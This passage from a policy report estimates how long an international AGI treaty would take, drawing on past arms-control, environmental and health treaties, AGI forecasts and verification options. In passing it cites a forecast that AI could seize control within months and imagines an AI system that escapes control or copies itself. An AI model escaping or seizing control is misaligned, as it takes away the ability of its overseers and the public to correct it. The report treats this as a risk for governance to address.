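Four of the sixteen treaties have an international body inspect sites inside member states: the IAEA Statute, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Their median time to adoption was 2.8 years, compared with 3.7 years for the other twelve.

The four treaties differ more in how long they took to enter into force. The IAEA Statute was in force 2.6 years after the mandate, the Non-Proliferation Treaty after 4.3 years and the Chemical Weapons Convention after 13.2 years. The test ban treaty is still not in force after more than 33 years. The median is 8.7 years, but it means little when the four numbers are so different.

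Both quick treaties date from before 1971. The Non-Proliferation Treaty could also rely on the IAEA, which already had inspectors, though each state still had to negotiate its own inspection agreement with the agency afterwards. The two later treaties that created new inspectorates are among the three slowest in the table. A treaty creating an AGI agency with a right to enter laboratories would resemble those two more than the climate convention, so the overall median of five years is little reason to expect it to be quick.

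The test ban also shows that a treaty can be widely ratified and still not be in force. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* lists 178 ratifications, more than most treaties ever get. But the treaty cannot enter into force until all 44 states named in its text ratify it, and only 35 have.

### Talks that produced no treaty

The table includes only negotiations in which states agreed on a text. Leaving out talks that failed or never ended makes negotiation look faster than it is, as a small made-up example shows.

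Suppose nine sets of talks start in the same year. Five produce treaties, after 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 years, and the other four are still going after ten years. The median for all nine is 5 years, the time the fifth-fastest took, compared with 3 years for the finished treaties alone. The figure for all nine is more useful to a government about to start talks, because it does not know which group it will be in. The average for all nine can't be calculated yet, because nobody knows when, or whether, the last four will finish.

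Four real cases belong beside the sixteen treaties:

- In March 1995 the Conference on Disarmament agreed a mandate for a treaty to ban the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons. It has not produced a text in more than 31 years.
- The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention set up a group in September 1994 to write a protocol on verification. The talks collapsed in the summer of 2001, after almost seven years, when the United States rejected the draft.
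- A General Assembly committee has been working on a comprehensive convention against terrorism since 2000.
- The UN Environment Assembly ordered talks on a plastics treaty in March 2022 and wanted them finished by the end of 2024. Sessions in December 2024 and August 2025 both ended without agreement on a text.

Including these four failures raises the median time from mandate to adoption from 3.4 to 4.0 years. The median time to entry into force rises more, from 5.1 years to between 6.2 and 8.3, because seven of the twenty cases are then not in force. Where it falls in that range depends on how quickly states bring the cybercrime, pandemic and plastics treaties into force. Even these figures may be too low, because there have surely been other, less well-known failures.

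Two of the four failures were about verifying or limiting weapons. Counting talks on arms control with inspections, as well as treaties, gives a success rate well below the one in the table.

Published figures also leave out negotiations that did not produce a treaty. During a dispute over a copyright treaty, Knowledge Ecology International, a non-profit that works on intellectual property, collected data on how long treaty texts take to negotiate. The US government had argued that a treaty would take very long and that a non-binding recommendation would be better. The organisation used its figures to answer that argument, but acknowledged that all of its cases were successful negotiations. In trade, the best-known omission would be the World Trade Organization's Doha Round. *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* (Moser and Rose, 2012) described the round as having gone on for more than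 a decade with "no end in sight".

### What statistical studies have found

Knowledge Ecology International's *Number of Countries to Enter into Force* covers a larger sample of 50 agreements. The 21 that were not mainly about intellectual property took a median of 1.86 years from adoption to entry into force, almost the same as the 1.9 years in the table above. Their mean was 3.42 years because a few treaties were very slow. The 29 intellectual property agreements had a median of 3.56 years, even though they typically needed only 5 countries to take effect, compared with 20 for the others.

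Environmental conventions took an average of 32 months, according to *From the Archives*, a 1990s note in the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The two newest at the time, on climate and biodiversity, took only 22 and 19 months.

*Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain* (Korula, 1992) found a longer delay, averaging 4.16 years, for 61 environmental treaties and 31 European parties. The two results don't conflict, because the first measures the time until a treaty takes effect for anyone, while Korula measured how long each country took to join, including those that joined years later. Korula's measure may be more relevant to an AGI treaty, which would depend on a handful of countries that might not be among the first to join.

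Korula found no statistically significant difference in ratification speed between parliamentary democracies and the communist states of Eastern Europe. Korula had expected the democracies to be slower, because communist parliaments approved whatever they were given. The treaty's subject mattered more. Countries took an average of 2.5 years to accept treaties on the atmosphere and 5.2 years to accept those on river and marine pollution. The true average delay was longer, because Korula included only treaties that had entered into force. This left out the Law of the Sea Convention, which by then had been waiting ten years to enter into force. Korula also cites an earlier study by Bertram Spector, which found a delay of 5.8 years for 33 international environmental agreements over seven decades, also all in force.

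Spilker and Koubi studied whether states ratify treaties at all, using data on 162 countries and 220 environmental agreements from 1950 to 2000. States were less likely to ratify "hard" treaties, such as those with procedures for settling disputes, and less likely to ratify when their constitution required a supermajority in the legislature. An AGI treaty with inspections would be among the hardest. But these findings are correlations among environmental agreements, and Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa (2022) note in *The Participation Dilemma* that most economic research on joining such agreements has used game theory rather than data.

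There is less research on the first period. Gilligan and Simonelli (2006), in *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations*, wrote that scholars knew very little about what happens during the bargaining, and assembled data on 170 agreements. Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, studied the length of talks on 168 agreements and found that when an intergovernmental organisation made the first proposal, talks on security took longer and talks on other subjects were shorter. If this holds for AGI, a first draft from the UN would shorten the talks only as long as governments saw the treaty as a matter of science or development rather than security.

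Treaties meant to last longer also seem to take longer to negotiate. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff, 2015) examined a random sample of agreements on different issues. Those with no expiry date took twice as long to negotiate as those that had one or were otherwise short-term. Governments presumably bargain harder over terms they expect to live with for decades. A first AGI treaty that expired after, say, five years might be quicker to agree, though the study does not prove that adding an expiry date to a given treaty would halve its negotiating time.

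Moser and Rose studied 88 regional trade agreements, negotiated outside the UN, from 1988 to 2009. The talks took 28 months on average, according to VoxEU's *Why do trade negotiations take so long*. That is a year less than the median for the sixteen treaties, but trade talks usually involve far fewer countries.

### A mandate in December 2027

The General Assembly passes many of its resolutions in December, at the end of the main part of its annual session. Since no government has yet proposed a mandate for an AGI treaty, December 2027 is an optimistic but possible date for one. Past durations would then give this calendar:

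| Pace | Text adopted | Treaty in force |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest of the sixteen in each column | Mid-2028 | Summer 2030 |
| Median of the treaties in the table | Spring 2031 | January 2033 |
| Median with the four failed or unfinished talks | End of 2031 | Early 2034 to spring 2036 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Mid-2036 | Early 2041 |
| Law of the Sea Convention | Spring 2039 | Late 2051 |

The two dates in the first row come from different treaties, the nuclear weapons ban and the IAEA Statute, because no treaty in the table was fastest at both stages. Of the thirteen treaties in force, the middle seven took between 4.1 and 8.1 years in total. At that pace, an AGI treaty would enter into force between early 2032 and early 2036.

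These comparisons give only a rough forecast, because they assume that an AGI treaty would take about as long as a typical treaty in a small and rather mixed group. Governments might move much faster after an accident or a sudden advance in AI. They might also move more slowly than ever, because few earlier treaties required the most powerful states to restrain a technology they were racing to build.

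### When AGI might arrive

Forecasts of AGI now range from next year to the 2040s and beyond. The shortest well-documented forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) says a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. The term means AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028, a milestone beyond most definitions of AGI.

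Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as before and that AI itself causes perhaps 80% of the speed-up. They then extended recent trends in several ways, and most of these simple extrapolations have the superhuman researcher arriving between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The METR estimate is very uncertain, as METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. Only three months earlier, the forecasters' own model had put the chance of such rapid acceleration below 4%, and they have not settled on why it was wrong. They published quickly and warned of possible errors, though they thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

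Others took the same news seriously and predicted later dates. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026). *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions from that month, including those of many sceptics and of the researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks AI could seize control within 6 to 12 months.

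The researcher Ege Erdil gives one of the longer forecasts, a median of 2040 for full automation of work (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Systems that meet less demanding definitions of AGI would come earlier. Even Erdil sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more capable than any human expert before 2029.

Set against the sixteen treaties, the forecasts look like this, with each count starting from a mandate in December 2027:

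| Forecast | Time after the mandate | Treaties adopted by then | Treaties in force by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI better than top experts before 2028, 35–65% likely (Lifland and colleagues) | Under a month | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| AI better than any expert before 2029, about 20% likely (Erdil) | About a year | 1 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Superintelligence by the end of 2030 (Patel) | 3 years | 6 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
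| Full automation in 2040, median (Erdil) | 12 to 13 years | 16 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

If the AI Futures Project is right, AGI could arrive before the General Assembly votes on a mandate, and even a treaty completed as fast as any before it would be too late. On Patel's forecast, a treaty would have to enter into force at least as quickly as the IAEA Statute did to be in time. On Erdil's median forecast, states would have time for a treaty of ordinary difficulty, but not for one that took as long as the Chemical Weapons Convention.

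A treaty that comes after AGI could still govern who may build more systems and how states share the benefits. But it could not set safety conditions for the first AGI system, which is much of what the expert panel wanted it for. Moving the vote on the mandate forward to the spring of 2027 would save only about eight months.

### The "ten, twenty, or more years" estimate

Counting from the mandate, most of the sixteen treaties took less time to enter into force than the Millennium Project warned an AGI treaty might take. Eleven were in force within ten years. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the Law of the Sea Convention and the test ban exceeded ten years, and the last two also exceeded twenty. The Cybercrime Convention and the Pandemic Agreement are still under ten years and may or may not enter into force within that time.

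The Pandemic Agreement could take ten years. Its negotiators held thirteen formal rounds, according to The Oxford Blue, but left a central dispute, over how countries share samples of dangerous germs and the benefits of research on them, to a later annex. Health Policy Watch's *The Pandemic Agreement is adopted entry into force awaits an annex* reported in 2025 that states could not sign until they had agreed the annex, and that collecting the 60 ratifications the agreement needs could then take years.

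The estimate looks better when judged by what it measured, because it started in late 2022 at the earliest, rather than with a mandate, and included time to set up a working system of governance. If the Assembly passed a mandate in December 2027 and the talks went at the median pace, the treaty would enter into force in January 2033, about ten years after the warning. An inspectorate might need several more years unless states prepared it in advance, as they did for chemical weapons. Ten years is thus a reasonable guess for an AGI treaty that goes about as well as most treaties do. A treaty delayed like the Law of the Sea Convention or the test ban would take twenty years or more, as has already happened with one of the four treaties with inspectors.

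## Why were some treaties quick and others slow?

Treaties moved quickly when they required little that governments had not already accepted, and slowly when they let inspectors into sensitive sites, divided up something valuable or needed the consent of states that did not want them. A crisis or a deadline sometimes helped, mostly because it led governments to settle for less. An AGI treaty that only required states to report incidents would resemble the quick cases, while one with licences, inspections and an agency would face almost every obstacle that has delayed the slow ones.

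### The Chernobyl conventions

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident only on 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. On 21 May the IAEA's board told experts to draft two treaties, one on early warning of accidents and one on emergency help. The experts drafted both in about four weeks in July and August, and the agency's members adopted them on 26 September. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident entered into force on 27 October, six months after the explosion and just over five months after the board told experts to start drafting.

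Secrecy had been the obstacle. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States, governments did not accept a binding duty to report accidents, and by January 1985 the IAEA had produced only voluntary guidelines. Chernobyl made secrecy very hard to defend, and the experts could start from the text of the guidelines.

The new duty was also small. A country must report an accident that could spread dangerous radiation to another country, and say when and where it happened and what is known about the cause. It does not have to admit inspectors, change its reactors or pay compensation. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is optional, which kept the most sensitive military questions out of the talks. Only three states had to consent before the convention took effect, and they could do so simply by signing.

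Rules on how to run reactors safely took far longer. States adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, and it entered into force in October 1996, more than ten years after the accident. Even then, governments agreed only to report on their own safety measures and discuss one another's reports.

### The climate convention

In December 1990 the General Assembly called for a convention on climate change to be ready to sign at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. Dozens of presidents and prime ministers were due to attend, so missing the deadline would have been a very public failure.

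The main dispute was whether rich countries would have to limit their emissions. The European Community wanted them to return carbon dioxide emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, and the United States refused any binding target. Shortly before the deadline, negotiators agreed on policies "with the aim of returning" emissions to 1990 levels. They put the 1990 level in one paragraph and the date in another, so that neither was a firm duty. Delegates adopted the text on 9 May, about four weeks before the summit, and the convention entered into force in March 1994.

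The compromise postponed binding targets by almost 11 years, until the Kyoto Protocol. A dispute over the voting rule for the climate talks has lasted even longer. In 1991 oil-producing countries had the rule put in brackets, which mark text that states have not agreed on, and the brackets remain, according to Eco-Business' *Could voting break the plastics treaty deadlock?*.

Negotiators on plastics and pandemics also had deadlines and missed them. The climate negotiators met theirs because the states that wanted firm targets were willing to drop them. Supporters of an AGI treaty could probably also get a text signed at a summit if they were willing to leave out the red lines.

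### Inspecting chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention took 8.5 years to negotiate, about five years longer than the median treaty. Many ordinary industrial chemicals can also be used to make weapons, so a ban would mean little unless inspectors could visit private factories as well as army depots. Governments and companies worried that these inspections would expose military and commercial secrets.

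The hardest issue was the "challenge inspection", in which one country demands an inspection of a suspicious site in another. In April 1984 the United States proposed inspections at very short notice that countries could not refuse. The Soviet Union rejected this as a licence to spy, and the talks made little progress on the issue for three years. In August 1987 the Soviet government, by then led by Mikhail Gorbachev, accepted compulsory challenge inspections. Western governments then had to consider what Soviet inspectors might see at Western bases, and in 1991 the United States and some of its allies proposed a weaker version.

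The solution was "managed access", which British officials had helped to develop through practice inspections at their own military sites. The inspected country cannot refuse a visit, but it can wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country before letting them into the site. It can also remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers, provided it tries to answer the suspicion in other ways. Practice visits to chemical plants also reassured chemical companies about routine inspections, and they came to support the treaty. The end of the Cold War helped too, since the two countries with the largest stockpiles no longer expected to need them.

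Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention spent three years getting challenge inspections accepted in principle and another five settling how they would work. No country requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

Managed access would be harder to apply to AGI. A chemical inspector can take a sample from a pipe while the computers are off, but at an AI laboratory the computers hold most of the evidence. Inspectors would need a way to check what a company had trained without being able to copy it.

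### Sharing benefits from the high seas

Negotiators on the high seas treaty had to decide who should profit from marine genetic resources, the genes of sponges, microbes and other ocean life that companies might use to make drugs or cosmetics. Developing countries argued that resources beyond any country's waters were the common heritage of humankind, so the profits should be shared. Richer countries, whose laboratories did most of the collecting, cited the principle of freedom of the high seas.

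States dealt with much of this before the mandate. A General Assembly working group first met in 2006, and in 2011 it recommended negotiating a package, so that countries that mainly wanted either protected areas at sea or a share of benefits would have to discuss both. The mandate for a treaty conference followed in December 2017.

The conference then took 5.5 years. The pandemic added about two years by delaying the fourth session from March 2020 to March 2022. The fifth session, in August 2022, ran out of time before settling money and other questions, and delegates finished the text in March 2023. They accepted both the principle of common heritage and the principle of freedom of the high seas, without ranking them. Developed countries will pay into a fund straight away, in proportion to their contributions to the treaty's budget, until the parties agree how to charge for using the resources.

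The rules also allowed a vote. Russia distanced itself from the text when it was adopted in June 2023 but did not ask for one. *Obstructionist Tactics in Decision Making* (2024), a campaign paper on the plastics talks, says the objecting country held back out of deference to developing countries. The paper argues that the possibility of a vote encourages compromise, and that a vote is usually not needed.

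Without the pandemic delay, the conference would have taken about 3.5 years, close to the median. Most of the time states spent on benefit sharing came earlier, during 11 years of preparatory talks that also covered other disputes.

### The pandemic annex

A similar dispute is holding up the WHO Pandemic Agreement. When a dangerous germ appears, scientists elsewhere need samples and genetic data quickly so that companies can develop tests and vaccines. Many developing countries shared such material during the COVID-19 pandemic and then waited a long time for vaccines. They now want guarantees in return for sharing.

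WHO's members decided in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic agreement and aimed to finish by May 2024. They adopted the text a year late, on 20 May 2025, and only by moving the details of how countries would share pathogen samples in return for vaccines, treatments and tests into an annex. Members must agree on that annex before anyone can sign. The agreement already outlines the exchange. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would offer WHO 20% of their production of these products, at least half of it as a donation.

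The annex was due in May 2026 but was not ready, so WHO's assembly allowed another year. *WHA79* (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan, 2026), a report for the Third World Network, which is sympathetic to developing countries, attributes the delay largely to developed countries' reluctance to make users sign a binding contract when they obtain a germ or its genetic sequence. Nigeria, India and many others want such contracts because a company that already has the data has little reason to negotiate.

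Opponents of strict conditions argue that manufacturers may be able to get genetic sequences elsewhere, so the conditions could slow research without securing any vaccines. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Pakistan rejected this argument in November 2026. Pakistan replied that finding data somewhere is not the same as having timely, lawful and traceable access, and that countries will share faster when they can see what they get back. African countries have proposed that germs and data stay under national or regional control, and that manufacturers get access only after signing a benefit-sharing contract with WHO.

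The Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress on both access and benefits after a two-week round of talks that ended on 13 November 2026, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the target for finishing the annex. Even if negotiators meet it, the dispute will have delayed the start of ratification by two years, on top of the year they lost before adoption.

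### Plastics and the missing vote

An expert group studied plastic pollution from 2018 to 2020, before the UN Environment Assembly ordered treaty talks. About 100 countries want the treaty to limit the production of plastic. Saudi Arabia, the United States and other oil producers oppose limits and would rather improve waste management.

The draft rules of procedure allowed a two-thirds vote "as a last resort", but nobody has invoked this rule. At the session in Paris in 2023, Saudi Arabia, supported by Iran, India, Brazil and China, refused to go on until the committee put the rule in brackets. Eco-Business reports that delegates spent two of their five days on this dispute. UNEP's *Draft rules of procedure for the work of the intergovernmental negotiating committee* (2024) reproduces the statement they ended with, which says that if anyone invokes the rule, "members will recall this lack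 of agreement".

Because countries could not in practice call a vote, opponents of production limits had little reason to compromise. By the failed Geneva session of August 2025, the draft articles had so many brackets that delegates struggled to read them, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 5–15 August 2025* (2025). Two days before the session ended, the chair replaced them with a new text that many delegates thought ignored their work. One delegate said that constructive talks began only on the last day, among about 15 countries.

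Observers disagree about whether a vote would have saved the talks. Renewable Matter reports that Magnus Løvold of the Norwegian Academy of International Law thinks the voting rule was available and that ambitious countries lacked the courage to use it. The chair, however, had treated the rule as bracketed, meaning not yet agreed. David Azoulay, a lawyer who supports a strong treaty, told Eco-Business that voting would have brought agreement "very, very much closer". Fernando Tormos-Aponte of the Just Transition Alliance, a campaign group, warned that states on the losing side might leave.

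The supporters of production limits also lacked a two-thirds majority. If all 183 countries in Geneva had voted, they would have needed 122 votes, and only about 100 countries wanted limits. A vote might have produced a treaty, but probably one without those limits.

Talks on the plastics treaty resume in Nairobi in March 2027, more than two years after the end-of-2024 deadline. The new chair, Julio Cordano, thinks a deal is possible there, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026). He has written a guide for negotiators that includes optional wording to exclude plastic production from the treaty. KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits* reports that environmental groups are furious about this. If states accept the wording, they could finish quickly by leaving out the main dispute, as the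 climate negotiators did.

### Autonomous weapons

Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, have made less progress. They began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. After more than 12 years, states have not even agreed on a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

Negotiations on an AI weapons treaty came closer in late 2026, when Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. A Peruvian diplomat then suggested 30 days over two years, with a draft by 2028. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes both plans and notes broad political support for controls, as 163 countries had just voted for a General Assembly resolution on the subject.

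The conference in Geneva accepted neither plan in full. On 21 November it told a group of government experts to draft an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the result to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war cover these weapons. The Swiss government called the outcome a significant step forward, and the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

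Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. If all 98 are parties to the convention, they would have had the two-thirds majority that supporters of plastic limits lacked. They could also ask the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, for a mandate. They have stayed in the consensus forum partly because they want rules that the main military powers will follow. Supporters of an AGI treaty would face the same choice. The Geneva result is the closest recent evidence of how two permanent members respond to binding rules on military AI.

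### How an AGI treaty compares

The table compares two versions of an AGI treaty on the factors that mattered in these cases. Under the narrow version, states would only have to tell one another about serious AI incidents. The full version would add licences, inspections and an agency.

| Factor | Incident notification | Licensing, inspections and an agency |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the duty | Helps: states report but do not have to stop anything | Slows: governments may have to halt valuable work |
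| Existing text | Helps a little: some laws already require companies to report incidents | Slows: states have not agreed thresholds or red lines |
| Inspection | Helps: none | Slows: inspectors would need access to secret models and data centres |
| Sharing benefits | Neutral: mostly information and emergency help | Slows: access to models, computing power and money |
| Objectors | Neutral: the duty is small, but secrecy matters to major powers | Slows: it needs the United States and China |
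| Deadline | Neutral: none yet | Neutral: none yet |

The narrow version compares well, but it would be harder to write than the nuclear convention. Foreign instruments can detect radiation that crosses borders, so a government that hides a nuclear accident risks exposure. But an AI company may be the only one to know that its system has escaped control, so governments would first need laws that make companies tell them. The EU's AI Act already requires this for the most capable general-purpose models, and California passed a reporting law in 2025.

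It may also be unclear which country has to report an AI incident. A reactor accident happens in one place, and the country where it happens must report it. In November 2025 Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to do much of the work in a hacking campaign against about 30 organisations. The developer was American, the alleged attackers were Chinese and the targets were in several countries.

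These problems seem solvable. If governments drafted the treaty in an existing body and required few ratifications, a reasonable guess is that it would take one to three years from mandate to entry into force. Governments could use such a treaty to share warnings about near misses, but it would not stop anyone from building a dangerous system.

None of the factors in the table favours the full version of the treaty. The best comparison is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also put inspectors into private companies and took 13 years from mandate to entry into force. An AGI treaty could be quicker if a few powerful governments became frightened enough to settle the main terms among themselves. It could also be slower, because chemical weapons were losing their military value by 1990, while governments expect AI to become much more valuable.

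### Would a crisis speed things up?

Governments have reached some agreements very quickly after past shocks, but not usually the demanding ones. This is relevant to an AGI treaty because many of its supporters expect governments to act after a serious accident.

| Shock | What states agreed fairly soon | What they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Conventions on notification and emergency help, in force within 6 and 10 months | A convention on reactor safety, which took until 1996 |
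| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | A binding Security Council resolution on terrorist financing, after 17 days | A comprehensive convention against terrorism, still unfinished |
| Fukushima nuclear accident, March 2011 | A voluntary IAEA action plan, after six months | A binding amendment on reactor safety, which failed in 2015 |
| COVID-19, from early 2020 | A mandate for a treaty, in December 2021 | A treaty in force, more than six years later |

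A shock seems to speed up a treaty most when a text or a capable institution already exists and the new duty is small. For a few months, it makes objections look irresponsible. It does not settle who will pay or who will inspect whom, and it can make those disputes worse. COVID-19 gave every country a reason to want a pandemic agreement, but many developing countries also learned from it not to rely on voluntary promises, so they now insist on contracts.

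The effect also fades. Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) reports that one of the agreement's main negotiators warned in September 2026 that further delay could put the process at risk. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that several delegations at that month's talks on the annex agreed there was no reason to rush, given the stakes.

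An AI disaster might have a stronger effect than these cases suggest. Plastic pollution has never frightened the governments that block the plastics treaty, whereas an American or Chinese system that escaped human control would threaten the two countries whose consent matters most. But an incident that revealed how powerful a new system was could also make rival governments hurry to build their own. And if the first serious accident is very large, there may be no time to negotiate afterwards.

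The AI incidents of 2026 raised alarm, as Guterres's call for a framework showed, but governments did not act as quickly as they did after Chernobyl, when experts had a mandate within four weeks. By early December, no government had proposed a mandate for an AGI treaty, or even for a convention on reporting incidents, and the autonomous weapons conference had again put off the question of binding rules. None of the year's AI incidents did visible harm on the scale of Chernobyl, and no international body had reporting guidelines ready to turn into a treaty. Governments could write such guidelines now, without waiting for an accident, as the IAEA did in the year before Chernobyl.

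## What would states disagree about?

States would probably disagree about every important clause of an AGI treaty. The disputes over inspections and over access to technology look hardest, because inspectors would come close to some of the world's most valuable commercial and military secrets, and poorer countries want more of the chips and models that a safety treaty would restrict. No government has proposed such a treaty, so the best evidence of what states want comes from their votes and speeches on other AI texts. Most of the detailed options for a treaty come from researchers.

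### The vote of November 2026

In late November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions and includes all 193 member states, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47 abstentions, citing the UN's press release. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy UN ambassador, counted 42 abstentions, according to RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026).

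The draft backs the UN as a forum where governments can discuss AI for development, leaving military uses aside, but it would not start treaty talks. It also supports the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, which states created through the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). RAPSI reports that the draft stresses technology transfer, "digital sovereignty" and narrowing the digital divide. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reports in *尽管西方反对，俄罗斯仍在联合国推动通过一项人工智能决议* (2026) that the draft also says AI should not be the privilege of a few countries or companies.

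The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. The US may have meant open-source software, since Chumakov said other delegations had complained during the talks that it received too much attention. On behalf of the European Union, Ireland complained that the text departed from a previous commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before its substantive discussions had begun. The United Kingdom said the text lacked consensus, and Canada described its own objections as mainly procedural. Russia denied creating duplicate processes and said it had removed the most contentious passages.

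The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December, and no report of a vote had appeared by 5 December. The same states vote in both places, so the result will probably be similar.

The committee vote suggests that a sponsor can win a simple majority for a UN text on AI over American and European objections, but only narrowly. The 79 states in favour made up 58% of those voting for or against, and a two-thirds majority would have required 91 votes. The 2019 cybercrime mandate also received 79 votes.

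The vote is much weaker evidence of support for limits on AGI. The 79 states backed a text about access to technology, and some may oppose rules that slow it down. Some of the opponents, especially in the EU, already regulate AI strictly at home. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the members of the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the UN. Appointing experts is less contentious than setting policy, but the gap between the two votes suggests that a mandate with European sponsors could win far more votes than a Russian one. The United States can also win broad support when it leads. Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024) describes an American-led text that had more than 120 co-sponsors and passed without a vote.

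### Defining AGI and choosing a trigger

A treaty needs a definition of AGI to establish what it covers and a trigger to determine when each duty begins. Drafters could define AGI loosely in the opening articles and tie the duties to something easier to measure, such as computing power, tested capability or use.

Computing power is the easiest to measure. Engineers estimate the number of operations needed to train a standard language model by multiplying its parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) by the number of tokens (word fragments) it learns from, and then by six. A model with one trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. A developer knows this figure before training starts, so a government could require approval in advance. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than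 10²⁵ operations.

The weakness of this trigger is that better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computing. If the computing needed fell by two-thirds a year, a system that took 10²⁶ operations in 2027 would take about 10²⁵ in 2029. The parties would have to keep lowering the threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that each cut would bring in more companies and countries and make the treaty harder to enforce.

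A capability trigger comes closer to what people fear. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, gives as examples an AI that can copy itself without help, do a large share of today's intellectual work or carry out cyberattacks at a given level. Leading AI companies already use such thresholds in their safety policies. But nobody has yet specified capability levels in a way that a determined cheat could not evade. The duty might also begin too late, because a developer can test a system only after building at least part of it.

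A trigger based on use would apply when someone uses AI in a sensitive setting, such as policing or hiring. The EU regulates many AI products this way. This kind of trigger suits AGI poorly, because AGI by definition has no single use and might be dangerous in the laboratory before it has any users.

Researchers who want to limit AGI mostly base their definitions on computing power, while the EU considers both computing power and use. The United States might oppose any definition that names a particular technique, judging by its objection to the Russian draft. A reasonable compromise would require reporting above a set level of computing power and use capability tests to decide whether stricter duties apply. The parties would also need a quick way to change the thresholds. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows changes to its lists of chemicals without a full amendment if no party objects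 within a set period.

### Military systems

Governments have so far kept military AI out of the UN's general work on AI. A UN draft of the terms for the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue confined both to "the non-military domain" (UN, 2025), and Russia's draft resolution has a similar limit. The EU's AI Act and the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, also exclude defence.

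The United States and Russia have resisted even non-binding texts on military AI. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that both voted against a 2025 General Assembly resolution on the subject, although the United States had supported a similar one the year before. The American delegation warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The United States also opposed a resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems.

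Excluding military systems would make the treaty easier to sign, but it could leave out the most dangerous projects. A general-purpose model can both write advertisements and plan a cyberattack. A company could also train its most powerful system under a defence contract to avoid the treaty's rules.

Drafters could instead regulate how anyone, including a defence ministry, builds AGI, and leave its use in war to other talks. An army training an AGI system would then have to follow the same safety rules as a company. Drafters could also give military work a narrow exemption with conditions, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's inspection system does. Under that system, a state can withdraw nuclear material from inspection to fuel submarines if it first makes arrangements with the IAEA.

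France wants the Security Council to take an interest in AI. At a Council meeting in September 2026, it argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, replied that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

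### What inspectors could check

Verification involves two tasks, according to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Inspectors have to confirm that the AI work a country declares follows the rules, and that the country is not hiding other work. They could check four things:

| Check | What it can show | What it cannot show | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
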